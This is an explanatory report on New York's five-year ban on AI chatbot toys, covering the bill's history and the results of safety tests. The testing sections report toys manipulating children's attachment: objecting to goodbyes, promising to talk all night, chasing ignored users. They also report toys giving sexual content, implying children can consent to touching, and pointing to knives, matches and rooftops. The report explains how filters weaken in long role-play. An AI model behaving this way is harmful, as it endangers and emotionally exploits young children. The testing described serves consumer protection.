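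Other New York laws do apply to the service. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The copy of the 2025 law in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) also requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken, so it can work for children too young to read.

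The October law will probably change these toys more. From January 1, 2027, it bars companies from giving minors a chatbot that suggests it is alive or has human emotions, or that implies a personal relationship with the child. It also limits the chatbot's use of personal matters the child mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. The law allows these features only after the company has checked that the user isn't a minor, so a toymaker can't simply claim it didn't know the user's age. From that date, a company could therefore violate the law if its toy bear tells a child "I missed you."

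The penalties are heavier too, at up to $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can seek restitution. Penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

A company might decide that the New York market is no longer worthwhile and switch off its servers. The toy ban doesn't require the company to keep them running or to compensate families whose toys stop talking.

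## How the bill became law and the reasons Hochul gave

In early March 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes said at an event on AI that he was drafting a moratorium on chatbot toys. City & State reported that he didn't yet know who would sponsor the bill in the Assembly and that it was unclear whether Hochul would support it. Hochul signed the bill less than nine months later. By then, lawmakers had removed the official study that the ban would have allowed time for.

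### From bill to law

Gounardes introduced his bill, S.9408, on March 10. A New York bill has to pass the Senate and the Assembly with the same wording, so sponsors usually introduce a matching copy in each house. Assembly Member Rebecca Kassay, a Democrat from Port Jefferson on Long Island, introduced the Assembly's copy, A.11144, on April 24.

Kassay's bill moved quickly, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *A 11144* (2026). It went first to the Science and Technology Committee, where members amended it on May 8. On May 13 it moved to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that carry penalties, and members amended it again the next day. It reached the Rules Committee on May 20 and the Assembly's floor calendar on May 28.

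The Senate passed Gounardes's amended version, S.9408-A, on June 2. The same day, the Assembly substituted it for Kassay's bill, a routine step that lets both houses vote on the same bill. The Assembly then passed it, and *Assembly Bill A11144B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the status of Kassay's bill as "Via S9408 - Passed Assembly."

When Hochul signed the law, Kassay applauded "the nearly unanimous support of the Senate and Assembly," according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), which drew on the governor's press release. FastDemocracy has no roll call for the Assembly's version, A.11144, presumably because the Assembly voted on the Senate's bill instead.

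Hochul signed the bill 175 days after the Senate passed it. A long wait is normal in Albany because the legislature sends bills to the governor in batches over the rest of the year, often at times it has agreed on with the governor. The governor usually has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after receiving it, so the toy bill probably reached Hochul in mid-November. If Hochul had signed it by August 29, the ban would have been in force by Black Friday.

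Hochul signed the bill on November 24 at Grandma's Place, a book and toy shop in Harlem, as shown in a photograph in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026).

### Who lobbied

Most of the visible lobbying that spring was about a different bill, S.9051, which became the October law on chatbots used by minors. Common Sense Media (2026) said on June 5 that it had worked for more than a year to get the bill passed. Its chief executive, James Steyer, publicly urged Hochul to sign it, City & State (2026) reported. The Business Council opposed the bill and argued in a May 9 memo that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

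The toy bill seems to have caused much less of a public fight. Steyer supported the ban when Hochul signed it, but his statement that day doesn't show that his group lobbied for the bill in the spring. Gounardes named no outside supporters or opponents in his release on the Senate vote, published by the New York State Senate. Toy companies may have objected privately. If they did, they changed few votes, though they could have influenced the amendments.

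### What happened to the task force

In that June 2 release, Gounardes's office described a five-year moratorium during which an interagency task force would study the risks of chatbot toys. The bill the Senate passed that day does not provide for a task force or a study.

The original bill, in the March draft published by the New York State Senate, required an "interagency study." Four officials would have had to write a joint report and post it online: the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of DIGIT, the state's office for digital innovation and governance. They would have had four years from the start of the ban, leaving lawmakers a year to read the report before the ban expired.

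The draft listed fourteen subjects for the report and let the officials add others. The listed subjects included the educational value of the toys, emotional dependence, the replacement of human company, and differences between children at different stages of development. The officials would also have looked at how the toys respond to a child in danger, what happens to recordings, and whether parents use the parental controls. One item covered the business model, including subscriptions and virtual currencies.

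Kassay's original bill also contained the study. The amendments on May 8 removed it:

| Version | Date | Official study? | Whom can the attorney general sue? | Severability clause? | Wait before the ban starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.9408 | Introduced March 10 | Yes | Anyone the ban binds | Yes | 60 days |
| A.11144-A | Amended May 8 | No | Operators | Yes | 90 days |
| A.11144-B | Amended May 14 | No | Operators | No | 90 days |
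| S.9408-A, the signed version | Passed Senate June 2 | No | Operators | No | 90 days |

(A severability clause tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part of it.)

Lawmakers almost certainly dropped the study on purpose. The May 8 text, also published by the New York State Senate, leaves out the definitions of "child," "AI model training" and "data analytics" as well, all of which applied only to the study.

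The tidying left the definition of "user" in the law, although the rest of the new article never mentions users. The definition of "operator" also survived, and its history is relevant to whether the attorney general can sue ordinary shops. In the March draft, the enforcement section didn't mention operators. The word mainly identified the companies whose parental controls, data practices and security the four officials would examine. A shop that only stocks a talking bear has no such practices to examine, so retailers can also use this history to argue that they aren't operators.

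Cost is one plausible reason for dropping the study, which would have taken up staff time in four state offices. WAMC (2025) reported that Hochul vetoed 49 bills in one week of December 2025, many of which had costs she wanted to handle in the budget. Sponsors who remembered those vetoes had a good reason to keep their bill's cost low. But this is a guess, as the amended texts give no explanation.

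The June release was therefore out of date when Gounardes's office sent it out, probably because someone reused a description of the March bill. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a weekly update on state laws, repeated the mistaken claim that a task force would study the toys' developmental impact during the ban. It also described the ban as enacted, months before Hochul signed it.

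The study could still come back. Hochul often signs a bill on the condition that lawmakers later change it through a chapter amendment. Lawmakers usually pass these early the following year, so one for the toy ban might not appear until 2027. But there is little sign of such a deal. Neither Hughes's report on the signing nor Bot Mutiny's fairly detailed account of the governor's release mentioned planned changes. Bot Mutiny also pointed out that the release didn't name anyone who would study the toys or give a date for a report.

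Both sponsors still talked about research at the signing. Gounardes presented the pause as a chance to research how the toys affect children, and Kassay wanted the state to assess the technology and write meaningful regulations, according to statements that Bot Mutiny quoted. State agencies and university researchers can study the toys without an order from the legislature. But nobody is legally required to, so the ban could expire in 2032 with no official findings about whether the toys are safe.

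### Hochul's reasons

At the signing, Hochul talked mostly about what the toys say. She told reporters that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk that no parent would want a child to hear, according to Hughes. Her office supported this with PIRG's tests of chatbot toys, though its release referred to PIRG only as "a national consumer watchdog."

Hochul also argued that such talk is particularly bad coming from a toy, because a toy is something "that you trust with your child." She didn't develop the point much, but it is reasonable, because many parents who would watch a four-year-old use a chatbot on a phone would leave the same child alone with a stuffed panda.

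In a broader written statement, Hochul warned that "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys" could expose children to inappropriate conversations, manipulate their feelings or put their privacy at risk, according to BKReader's *New York Introduces Five-Year Ban on AI Chatbot Toys*. She also called herself New York's "first mom governor" and said protecting children was deeply personal.

She also addressed holiday shoppers, whom the ban would not protect until February. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* reported that she urged parents to find out what data a toy gathers, whether it contains an AI companion and whether it can talk freely with a child. A parent who follows this advice will avoid more toys than the law bans, since many toys can hold an open-ended conversation without meeting the legal definition of an AI companion.

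Hochul's main reason doesn't fit the law she signed very well, because the ban depends on whether a toy simulates a relationship, not on what it says about sex or matches. Her point about manipulated feelings fits much better.

### The sponsors' reasons

Gounardes and Kassay made a more precautionary case. According to the background section of Gounardes's June release, chatbot toys "have not yet been proven safe" for children at their most vulnerable stages of development. On this view, the state doesn't have to prove that the toys harm children before it stops sales. Gounardes compared the toys to Talky Tina, the talking doll from a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*. (He described a doll that takes advantage of a lonely child, though the doll in the episode mostly terrorizes the stepfather.)

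The sponsors worried most about emotional dependence. The release cited an unnamed study for the claim that the toys create attachment by being constantly available and personalizing their responses. It singled out children under five, who it said can't yet tell an AI from a person, and children who are isolated or have depression, anxiety or autism. It also said that children who spend too much time with these toys lose chances to learn empathy and communication from other people.

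Some of the evidence in the release was weak. It reported that nearly two-thirds of parents were concerned that AI toys would reduce time with friends and family, and that 63% expected less time for other kinds of play. These figures are a good reason to study the question, but they measure what parents fear and can't show that children with chatbot toys play less with their friends.

The sponsors' other arguments were about privacy and money. They objected that the toys record background conversations as well as a child's questions, and that some companies share the data for analytics and advertising. They also argued that because many of the toys have subscriptions or paid features, a company can encourage a child to depend on a companion and then charge the parents when the free time runs out. Harmful answers were only one item in the release's long list of concerns. Its examples included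 a Miko robot that suggested a roof or a window to a tester who asked for places to jump from. When Pluribus News covered the bill's passage, it summarized lawmakers' concerns as privacy and emotional health.

These reasons also explain why the ban is temporary. If explicit talk were the only problem, lawmakers could have permanently banned it and let toys that complied stay on sale. A five-year pause makes more sense if nobody knows yet how befriending a chatbot affects a three-year-old, even when the chatbot says nothing inappropriate. According to the release, lawmakers could extend the ban when it expired or allow the toys, possibly with rules. That choice will be harder without the report that the March bill required.

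### New York's two other chatbot laws

The toy ban is the third chatbot law Hochul has signed in two years. The first, part of the 2025 state budget, covers AI companions for users of any age and took effect in November 2025. WSHU (2025) reported that Hochul justified that law by citing "a time of unprecedented loneliness" in which young people turn to AI for friendship.

The 2025 law requires AI companions to have a suicide protocol and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, but it places few other limits on them. The reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). A companion that follows both rules can still remember its user, ask about feelings and act like a best friend.

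The law Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, targets that behavior when the user is a minor. It keeps twelve features from minors, including some that involve sexually explicit conversation or encourage self-harm and others that simulate companionship. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a supporters' fact sheet from May, put simulated companionship first in its summary of the bill. Attorney General Letitia James helped write the bill, and her office will make the rules on how companies check users' ages.

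At the signing of the toy bill, Hochul said that in January she would propose safety standards for the most advanced AI models, including a requirement to put independent experts inside AI companies.

### Why ban the toys as well?

The October law already restricts explicit talk and simulated friendship for children, so it isn't obvious why New York also needed a toy ban. Hochul's office described the ban as building on the two earlier laws, which doesn't really explain why it was necessary.

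The 2025 law leaves a gap for young children. A spoken reminder that a toy bear isn't human may help a lonely adult, but it probably does little for a three-year-old, especially if Gounardes is right that children under five can't tell the difference. The crisis protocol also doesn't suit a child who wants to jump off a bunk bed for fun, because that child isn't expressing a wish to get hurt.

The October law covers much more, but it lets companies sell a product as long as they leave out the listed features. A toymaker has to keep a language model from behaving in the forbidden ways, and no one can guarantee what a language model will say. The attorney general may learn about a failure only after a child has heard it. Under the toy ban, she can act while the toys are still in a warehouse. The ban also fits the sponsors' view that companies shouldn't sell these toys until someone has shown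 they are safe.

Lawmakers passed the two bills in the same week, so the argument for the toy ban can't have drawn on experience with how the October law's feature rules worked on toys. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reported that the Senate approved the toy ban on Tuesday, June 2, and the chatbot bill unanimously that Thursday, with the Assembly following on Friday.

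The case for having both laws is also weaker than it looks. The ban gives the attorney general a second case against a company that ignores the October law, and a way to stop sales. But it may add very little for toys that comply with the October law, because they probably fall outside the ban anyway. Gounardes had described a broader ban in March, when he first talked about teddy bears and Barbies.

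## What the toys said in safety tests

Hochul's main argument for the ban was about what chatbot toys say to children. The evidence comes mostly from adults who bought a few toys, talked to them and recorded the replies. In 2025 and 2026, these testers got sexually explicit answers from several toys, along with directions for finding knives and matches. One toymaker then greatly improved its product. Another promised a review, but its toy failed again a year later. None of the tests measured how often a child would hear such things in ordinary play.

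### Why the filters fail

Chatbot toys mostly run on language models built for adults, so they can give a four-year-old answers that are only suitable for an adult. In PIRG's 2026 test, the GoLabs AI Panda called lighting a match "simple," stressed the need to avoid burns and then gave step-by-step instructions, Daily Voice reported. The model's developer had little reason to train it to refuse questions about lighting matches, or about where people keep bleach or plastic bags, because adults have ordinary reasons to ask them.

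A toymaker therefore can't rely on the model's built-in refusals. It has to block a lot of ordinary household knowledge, but not all of it, because a child who asks what a match is needs some kind of answer. That boundary is hard to describe in written instructions. A list of forbidden words won't work either, since "Where are the plastic bags?" contains no word that would be on it.

PIRG objects to AI developers leaving this work to toy companies. Park (2026), PIRG's president, wrote that AI companies shouldn't "outsource something as important as child safety" to businesses that nobody knows anything about. The arrangement is also technically awkward, because the developer may never see the toy and the toymaker may have little experience with language models.

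Two toys with the same model can behave very differently, because each company writes its own instructions. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG had found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models by March 2026. In 2025, Murray and colleagues noticed that some companies were clearly trying to make their toys more suitable for children than an adult chatbot. But the toys' filters varied in effectiveness and sometimes failed completely.

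The same toy can give different replies to the same question, such as a refusal one time and a full answer the next. This happens because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one of the likelier words partly at random.

This makes a toy hard to test. Suppose a tester asks the same risky question 20 times, and each try has the same independent chance of a bad answer:

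| Chance of a bad answer on each try | Chance that all 20 tries are clean | Bad answers expected if children ask 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 10 |

These rates are hypothetical, but a toy that fails once in 100 tries would probably pass this test and still give about 100 bad answers if children asked 10,000 times. A toymaker's own tests could miss rare failures for the same reason.

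Filters also tend to weaken as a conversation goes on, partly because the toymaker's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text. Another likely cause is that language models continue whatever pattern they are given, so a toy that has gone along with every suggestion in a fifteen-minute game is more likely to go along with the next one. Topics can also drift. If each reply is only slightly bolder than the last, software that checks one reply at a time may not block any of them.

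Pretend play makes this harder because an instruction about how the panda behaves may not hold once the panda is playing a pirate, and long pretend games are a large part of what stuffed animals are for. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that some of the failures in PIRG's 2026 test came during extended conversations and imaginative role-play.

A company could limit the drift by starting a new conversation every ten minutes. The toy would then have no record of a game in progress unless the company carried over notes from the old conversation, and those notes might bring the drift back.

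### PIRG's November 2026 test

PIRG published its second test of chatbot toys in mid-November 2026, about a week before Hochul signed the ban. Its researchers took the child's place and talked to seven toys. Daily Voice named five of them: the GoLabs AI Panda, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear, a toy rocket called Curio Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo.

The panda and the bunny both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. Daily Voice didn't report how long the conversations were, so a parent can't tell from its account how long the filters lasted or whether a short bedtime chat is safe.

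The panda explained how to light a match and listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny, whose chatbot costs $4.99 a month, said where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags.

The bunny's answer about plastic bags ended, "Let's try checking those spots." A chatbot made for adults might well have listed the same kitchen drawers. The offer to help look probably came from the toy's character, since a toymaker that wants a cheerful playmate will instruct the model to suggest doing things together. The instruction that made the toy friendly seems to have made the answer more dangerous. Batteries are a similar worry, because a button battery can kill a child who swallows it, as Murray and colleagues warned in their 2025 report, which also covered chatbot toys.

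The explicit answers from toys for three-year-olds included advice on sexual practices. Wingfield also reported a more serious result: researchers found that the toys could suggest that a child can consent to sexual touching. This is false, and a child who believed it would be easier to abuse.

The other toys did better, at least on content. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations. Daily Voice reported on how the Curio rocket and the Ropet pet record their surroundings, not on explicit or dangerous replies. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports PIRG's own summary that "some had glitchy guardrails."

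A toy yeti from Ebloma may also have failed a safety test. A photo caption in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) described the toy as guiding young children to batteries and plastic bags, but didn't name the tester.

Two of the seven toys clearly failed, so a parent could have bought a seriously unsuitable toy in November 2026. But the tests are a poor basis for estimating how many such toys were on sale. Many of the AI toys on Amazon came from obscure vendors and could easily be worse than the brands PIRG picked.

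### Kumma improved and Alilo did not

For their 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys: Kumma, the Curio rocket, a Miko 3 and the Robot MINI from Little Learners. The conversation results covered the first three, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. PIRG found worrying behavior in all of them in conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. All three told researchers where to find things like matches, knives and plastic bags, as PIRG wrote in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*. (Two of the four also discouraged researchers from leaving.)

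FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was the worst by some distance. Researchers got it to discuss sex at length. They raised the subject, but PIRG reported that the bear would "take a single sexual topic we introduced" and become more graphic while adding new ideas of its own, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. This largely answers the complaint that the testers only got what they asked for, since the bear supplied most of the content after they introduced the topic.

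FoloToy briefly suspended sales of its AI toys. Its bear, Kumma, was back on sale in December 2025 and had already improved, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When PIRG retested Kumma for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even during longer chats, where it had failed before.

PIRG covered Alilo's bunny in a follow-up report published on December 11, 2025, a month after the Kumma findings. Researchers needed about twenty minutes and more goading to reach sexual topics with the bunny, compared with ten minutes for Kumma, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. The same conversation had begun with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King*.

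Alilo told NBC News that month that it was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process." In the statement as Daily Voice quoted it, the company didn't dispute what the researchers had heard. A year later the bunny again gave explicit answers. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," PIRG wrote. PIRG also said the filters had broken down and the toy had "eventually" given explicit information, which suggests that the filters worked for a while. Alilo may well have improved them, but not enough to last through a long conversation.

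FoloToy made its toy much better within a year, which weakens the argument that a language model in a toy will always end up talking about sex. PIRG itself has acknowledged that the technology could be useful to children. According to The National (2025), the group saw potential for personalized help with learning and cited research in which chatbots had improved children's language skills.

It is less clear what other companies can learn from Kumma. FoloToy might have switched to a newer model, rewritten its instructions, added a scanner or done all of these, and PIRG's tests don't show which. The company also had an unusually strong reason to act because it had become the best-known example of the problem, had lost its AI supplier, and could expect PIRG to test the bear again. A vendor that sells an unbranded plush toy through an online marketplace has much less to lose.

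As with most clean tests, Kumma's good result also doesn't rule out rare failures. The researchers would probably have missed a bad answer that came up only once in a few hundred conversations.

Alilo's case is discouraging because PIRG had publicly described what was wrong with the bunny, and the company had almost a year to correct it. Either Alilo didn't try very hard or it tried and failed. Nothing required it to show that its fix worked before it went on selling the toy to families with three-year-olds.

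### Common Sense Media's 27 percent

PIRG's tests show what a toy can be led to say, while Common Sense Media tried to measure how often toys give unsuitable replies. In its January 2026 assessment of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, it rated 27% of their replies as inappropriate for children, even though all three toys had filters for sensitive topics.

The researchers spoke to the toys aloud, using child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. In some sessions they asked set questions to see how the toy handled a particular situation, and in others they played freely. They judged the replies against the organization's rubric for what suits each age.

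The 27% figure depends heavily on the questions, and the method included set questions about sensitive situations. Asking about drugs and self-harm will produce a higher percentage than asking about animal sounds, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Grem's remarks during an afternoon of play would be unsuitable for a child. It also combines problems of very different seriousness, from self-harm and drugs to "inappropriate boundaries" and unsafe role-play.

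The assessment found that the toys could often tell a joke or sing a song on request, as long as they had heard the request correctly. When researchers presented an obvious stereotype, the replies often began by rejecting it. This fits the general pattern that filters work best when the wording makes the problem obvious. But the toys also gave wrong answers about subjects such as science and history in a confident tone. Filters for unsuitable content would not catch errors such as a wrong date, which are a serious fault in a product that parents buy mainly to help a child learn.

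In the exchange Gounardes cited in June, a Miko robot suggested a roof or a window when asked for places to jump from. The request doesn't mention death, injury or sadness, so a filter that looks for signs of suicidal thinking could easily miss it. To answer safely, the toy would need to recognize the danger of a child falling from a height. Any babysitter would recognize it immediately, and a language model often can too, but here the robot simply answered the question.

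Common Sense Media advised against AI toys for children 5 and under. It recommended "extreme caution" for children between 6 and 13, according to Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*. None of the test accounts had a stated age below 6, so the advice about the youngest children rests more on their stage of development than on what the toys said in the tests.

### Tests by journalists and British campaigners

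Several other tests, smaller than PIRG's, appeared in November 2026 as the holiday season began. They involved different toys and testers, which makes it less likely that PIRG just happened to pick unusually bad toys.

NBC News tested a plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which the seller advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. The toy gave detailed accounts of historical massacres, including sexual violence, Tangermann reported. The accounts were roughly what an adult would find in an encyclopedia. Like the panda's lesson on matches, they seem to be the normal output of a model built for adults.

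Tangermann's November article described the cat as "eagerly" recounting atrocities. Tangermann's December article, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, said that testers could easily coax it into doing so. The second description is less alarming because it implies that somebody steered the cat toward the subject. Still, a child who has heard the word "genocide" on the news might ask a toy about it, and the seller had promised safe play. NBC also found toys that switched from English to Mandarin without warning and toys that struggled to spell "apple."

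In the BBC's test, a reporter asked a teddy bear made for three-year-olds how babies are made, and the bear replied, "I can't help with killing you." TechRadar attributed the reply to an apparent mishearing. If so, the speech-recognition software turned the question into a request for help with suicide, and the filter worked as intended by refusing, but the bear still talked about killing to someone who hadn't mentioned it.

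This is roughly the reverse of the Miko exchange, in which a risky question got a helpful answer. More sensitive filters will catch more questions about roofs and windows, but they will also set off more crisis messages by mistake, especially with small children, whose speech the software often mishears. Nobody could find out who makes the BBC's bear, according to Stan (2026) in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, so it was hard to know who could adjust it.

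In Britain, the parent-led campaign group Set@16 tested a plush bunny sold for children aged three and up. The bunny gave sexual answers to a young child's innocent questions (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). One answer, like some replies in PIRG's test, appeared to imply that a child could consent to sexual touching by an adult. The British government said it was "urgently investigating."

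If the questions really were innocent, this is the most worrying of the November tests, because a child could reach explicit material without any steering. Much depends on the exact words and what came before them. Set@16 wants these toys off the market, so it has an interest in a dramatic result, although that doesn't make the result false. The same article's headline mentions another failure, in which a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Repeating a sentence is a lesser fault than generating it, but a filter in a child's toy should have blocked it in either case.

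Mortimer (2026) reported earlier in the month, in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, that the bunny was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Some makers may have tested their toys privately, but shoppers had no way of knowing what any such tests covered or whether the toys passed.

### How often a child would hear this

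All of these testers were looking for failures. That is a sensible way to inspect a product, but the results can't show how often the toys cause harm in ordinary play, just as a crash test doesn't measure how often people crash. The tests for one kind of failure also resemble what children do more closely than the tests for the other.

The tests are much better evidence about children's risk of hearing dangerous advice than about their risk of hearing explicit talk. Few four-year-olds will spend twenty minutes steering a conversation with a toy bunny toward sexual practices. A child might repeat a word picked up from an older sibling, and in the 2025 tests of Kumma one such word could be enough to prompt explicit replies, but most children will probably never hear the worst of them. Small children do ask where things are and how things work all day long, and they could easily ask about matches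 or a good place to jump from.

Long conversations aren't far-fetched either, since even the toys that cap free use at 30 hours a month allow an hour a day.

Adult testers may also have missed failures that children would cause. Small children speak less clearly than adults and change the subject more often, so mishearings like the one in the BBC's test could be more common in real homes. On the other hand, a young child might not understand an explicit answer, or might walk away before the toy finishes giving it.

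A national poll by Common Sense Media offers a little evidence from families. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate. The organization compared this with the 27% from its own test and concluded that the actual rate is much higher. But the 4% is a share of parents, while the 27% is a share of replies. If 27% of replies in everyday play were noticeably unsuitable, a parent who listened to 20 replies would hear about five unsuitable ones, and far more than 4% of parents would have reported a problem.

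The poll doesn't show that the toys are fine, either. A third of the parents were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate, as you would expect if children mostly play with these toys alone. Some of the parents who reported no problem may not have been there to hear one.

The BBC's report also included a family that tried AI toys for a week and heard no worrying remarks, according to *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026), an article on News Made Clear, a site that uses AI to write its news. A week with one family can rule out constant misbehavior, but it could easily miss rare disturbing replies. If a toy gave 50 replies a day and one in 1,000 was disturbing, a family would have about a 70% chance of hearing no disturbing replies that week. The same toy in 1,000 homes would produce around 350 of them in that time.

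Toy companies could measure how often their toys say unsuitable things better than any outside tester could, because many of them store the conversations. With parents' permission, a company could check a random sample of real conversations and publish how many were unsuitable. It would also have to disclose how much of what children say it stores on its servers.

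## Emotional attachment and children's development

Many critics would want chatbot toys off the shelves even if perfect safety filters stopped them from ever mentioning sex or knives, because they worry that small children will grow too attached to the toys. There is much less direct evidence of this harm than of explicit talk by the toys. The three closest studies, all from 2026, covered 98 children in total, and none tracked how children used a toy at home over several months.

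### How a child might come to depend on a toy

A child playing with an ordinary doll makes up both sides of the friendship. Murray and colleagues argued that a chatbot toy is different because it presents itself as having an inner life and expresses affection in return. A four-year-old whose toy says "I love hanging out with you" has less reason to treat the friendship as pretend.

Common Sense Media agrees with Gounardes that children under five can't reliably tell an AI from a person, but the research probably supports a gradual change with age more than a sharp cutoff. *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a study of children's attitudes toward a chatbot, cites earlier work based on parents' reports, which found that younger children were more likely than older ones to treat conversational systems as people and believe they were real. According to Rethinking Schools' *AI Under 6*, a magazine article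 that summarizes research on connected toys, some young children change how politely they speak so that the toy will like them.

The toy's design gives the child reasons to come back. It may use the child's name, remember earlier conversations and show excitement about the child's day, and it is never tired or busy. When a Common Sense Media tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, the robot answered, "Of course." When another tester raised a concern about overuse, Bondu, a plush dinosaur, replied, "I'm real as your friend." Bondu also sent several follow-up messages when a tester using a six-year-old's account ignored it.

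Some toys add rewards and paywalls. Miko 3 gave users a "daily bonus" of gems, which they could trade for stickers, and showed them a long list of grayed-out stickers they hadn't unlocked. After each exchange, its screen suggested four things to do next. The fourth was sometimes a Disney or Barbie feature that required a $14.99 monthly or $99 annual subscription, and it appeared whether or not the family subscribed. The ban's sponsors objected to companies charging parents for a companion their child depends on. Common Sense Media adds that a child may be distressed when the toy reaches its monthly cap.

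Finally, time with the toy displaces other activities. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Fairplay's Rachel Franz listed human contact and "time to play with all their senses" among the likely losses. The ban's sponsors worried that children would lose practice at empathy, which they get partly from being with people who are tired, disagree or want a turn. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) adds the concern that children, who normally learn trust from the adults who care for them, might extend it to a company's product.

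Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told a Senate committee that bots interfering with the bond between young children and caregivers would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences," as Murray and colleagues reported. His statement fairly describes expert opinion. Each step from attachment to harm is plausible, but a child could easily become attached to a chatbot toy without coming to prefer it to friends, just as many children love a stuffed rabbit and still prefer to play with their friends.

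### Toys that object to goodbyes

For PIRG's 2025 report, researchers told three toys that they had to leave. Two of the toys, Miko 3 and Curio's Grok rocket, sometimes tried to keep the conversation going. Grok answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. Miko 3 told one researcher, "I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." When another asked, "Can I go now?", the robot showed a scared expression, put its hands to its face and moved from side to side as if shaking its head.

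Other goodbyes went smoothly. Grok also said "Catch you later, space explorer," and Kumma, by far the worst of the three toys for explicit talk, said it would be there whenever the researcher wanted to talk. Murray and colleagues described their published replies as a sample, so they don't show how often goodbyes went badly.

The researchers also asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, and it said it would feel very sad. This is weaker evidence than the replies to plain goodbyes, where nobody had asked about the toy's feelings. A language model playing the part of a friend tends to say it would be sad when asked.

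When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had meant this to draw children back. A clumsy command system seems the more likely cause, because the sentence contains the word "play." Miko 3 also played "Mary Had a Little Lamb" to a Common Sense Media tester who had only named a favorite song, then resumed it each time the tester pressed stop. A video could distract a four-year-old from going out to play whether or not the company intended it to.

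Miko 3, the toy with the most emotional goodbyes, doesn't fit the usual account of attachment very well, because it had very little memory. In its ordinary mode in 2025, it couldn't name a researcher's favorite color immediately after he told it, though a separate chat mode kept such facts for a few exchanges. A toy like this might escape New York's ban, which on the ordinary reading covers only toys with both memory and emotional questions.

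Only adults said goodbye in these tests, and the tests didn't measure whether a sad reply makes a child stay longer. Small children often leave a toy without saying goodbye, and would then seldom hear these replies. A child who says goodbye politely is more likely to hear one, and may find it harder to ignore.

### Three- to five-year-olds with Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson at the University of Cambridge studied the age group that worries critics most. They filmed 14 children playing at London children's centers with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* that the children were 3 to 5 years old and that the study focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage.

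The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations. That seems right, since children also kiss teddy bears that can't talk. Researchers would have to watch similar children with the same plush toy switched off to find out what the chatbot adds.

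Gabbo's replies were a clearer problem. When a five-year-old said "I love you," the toy answered with a "friendly reminder" to follow "the guidelines provided." This sounds like a safety filter. Blocking talk of love is a crude way to prevent attachment, and it can leave an affectionate child with a cold, legalistic reply.

In a filmed exchange, a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy misheard, replied that it was a "happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. The researchers noted that this may have signaled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. Goodacre was more concerned that children might take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. The study can't show how often that happens at home.

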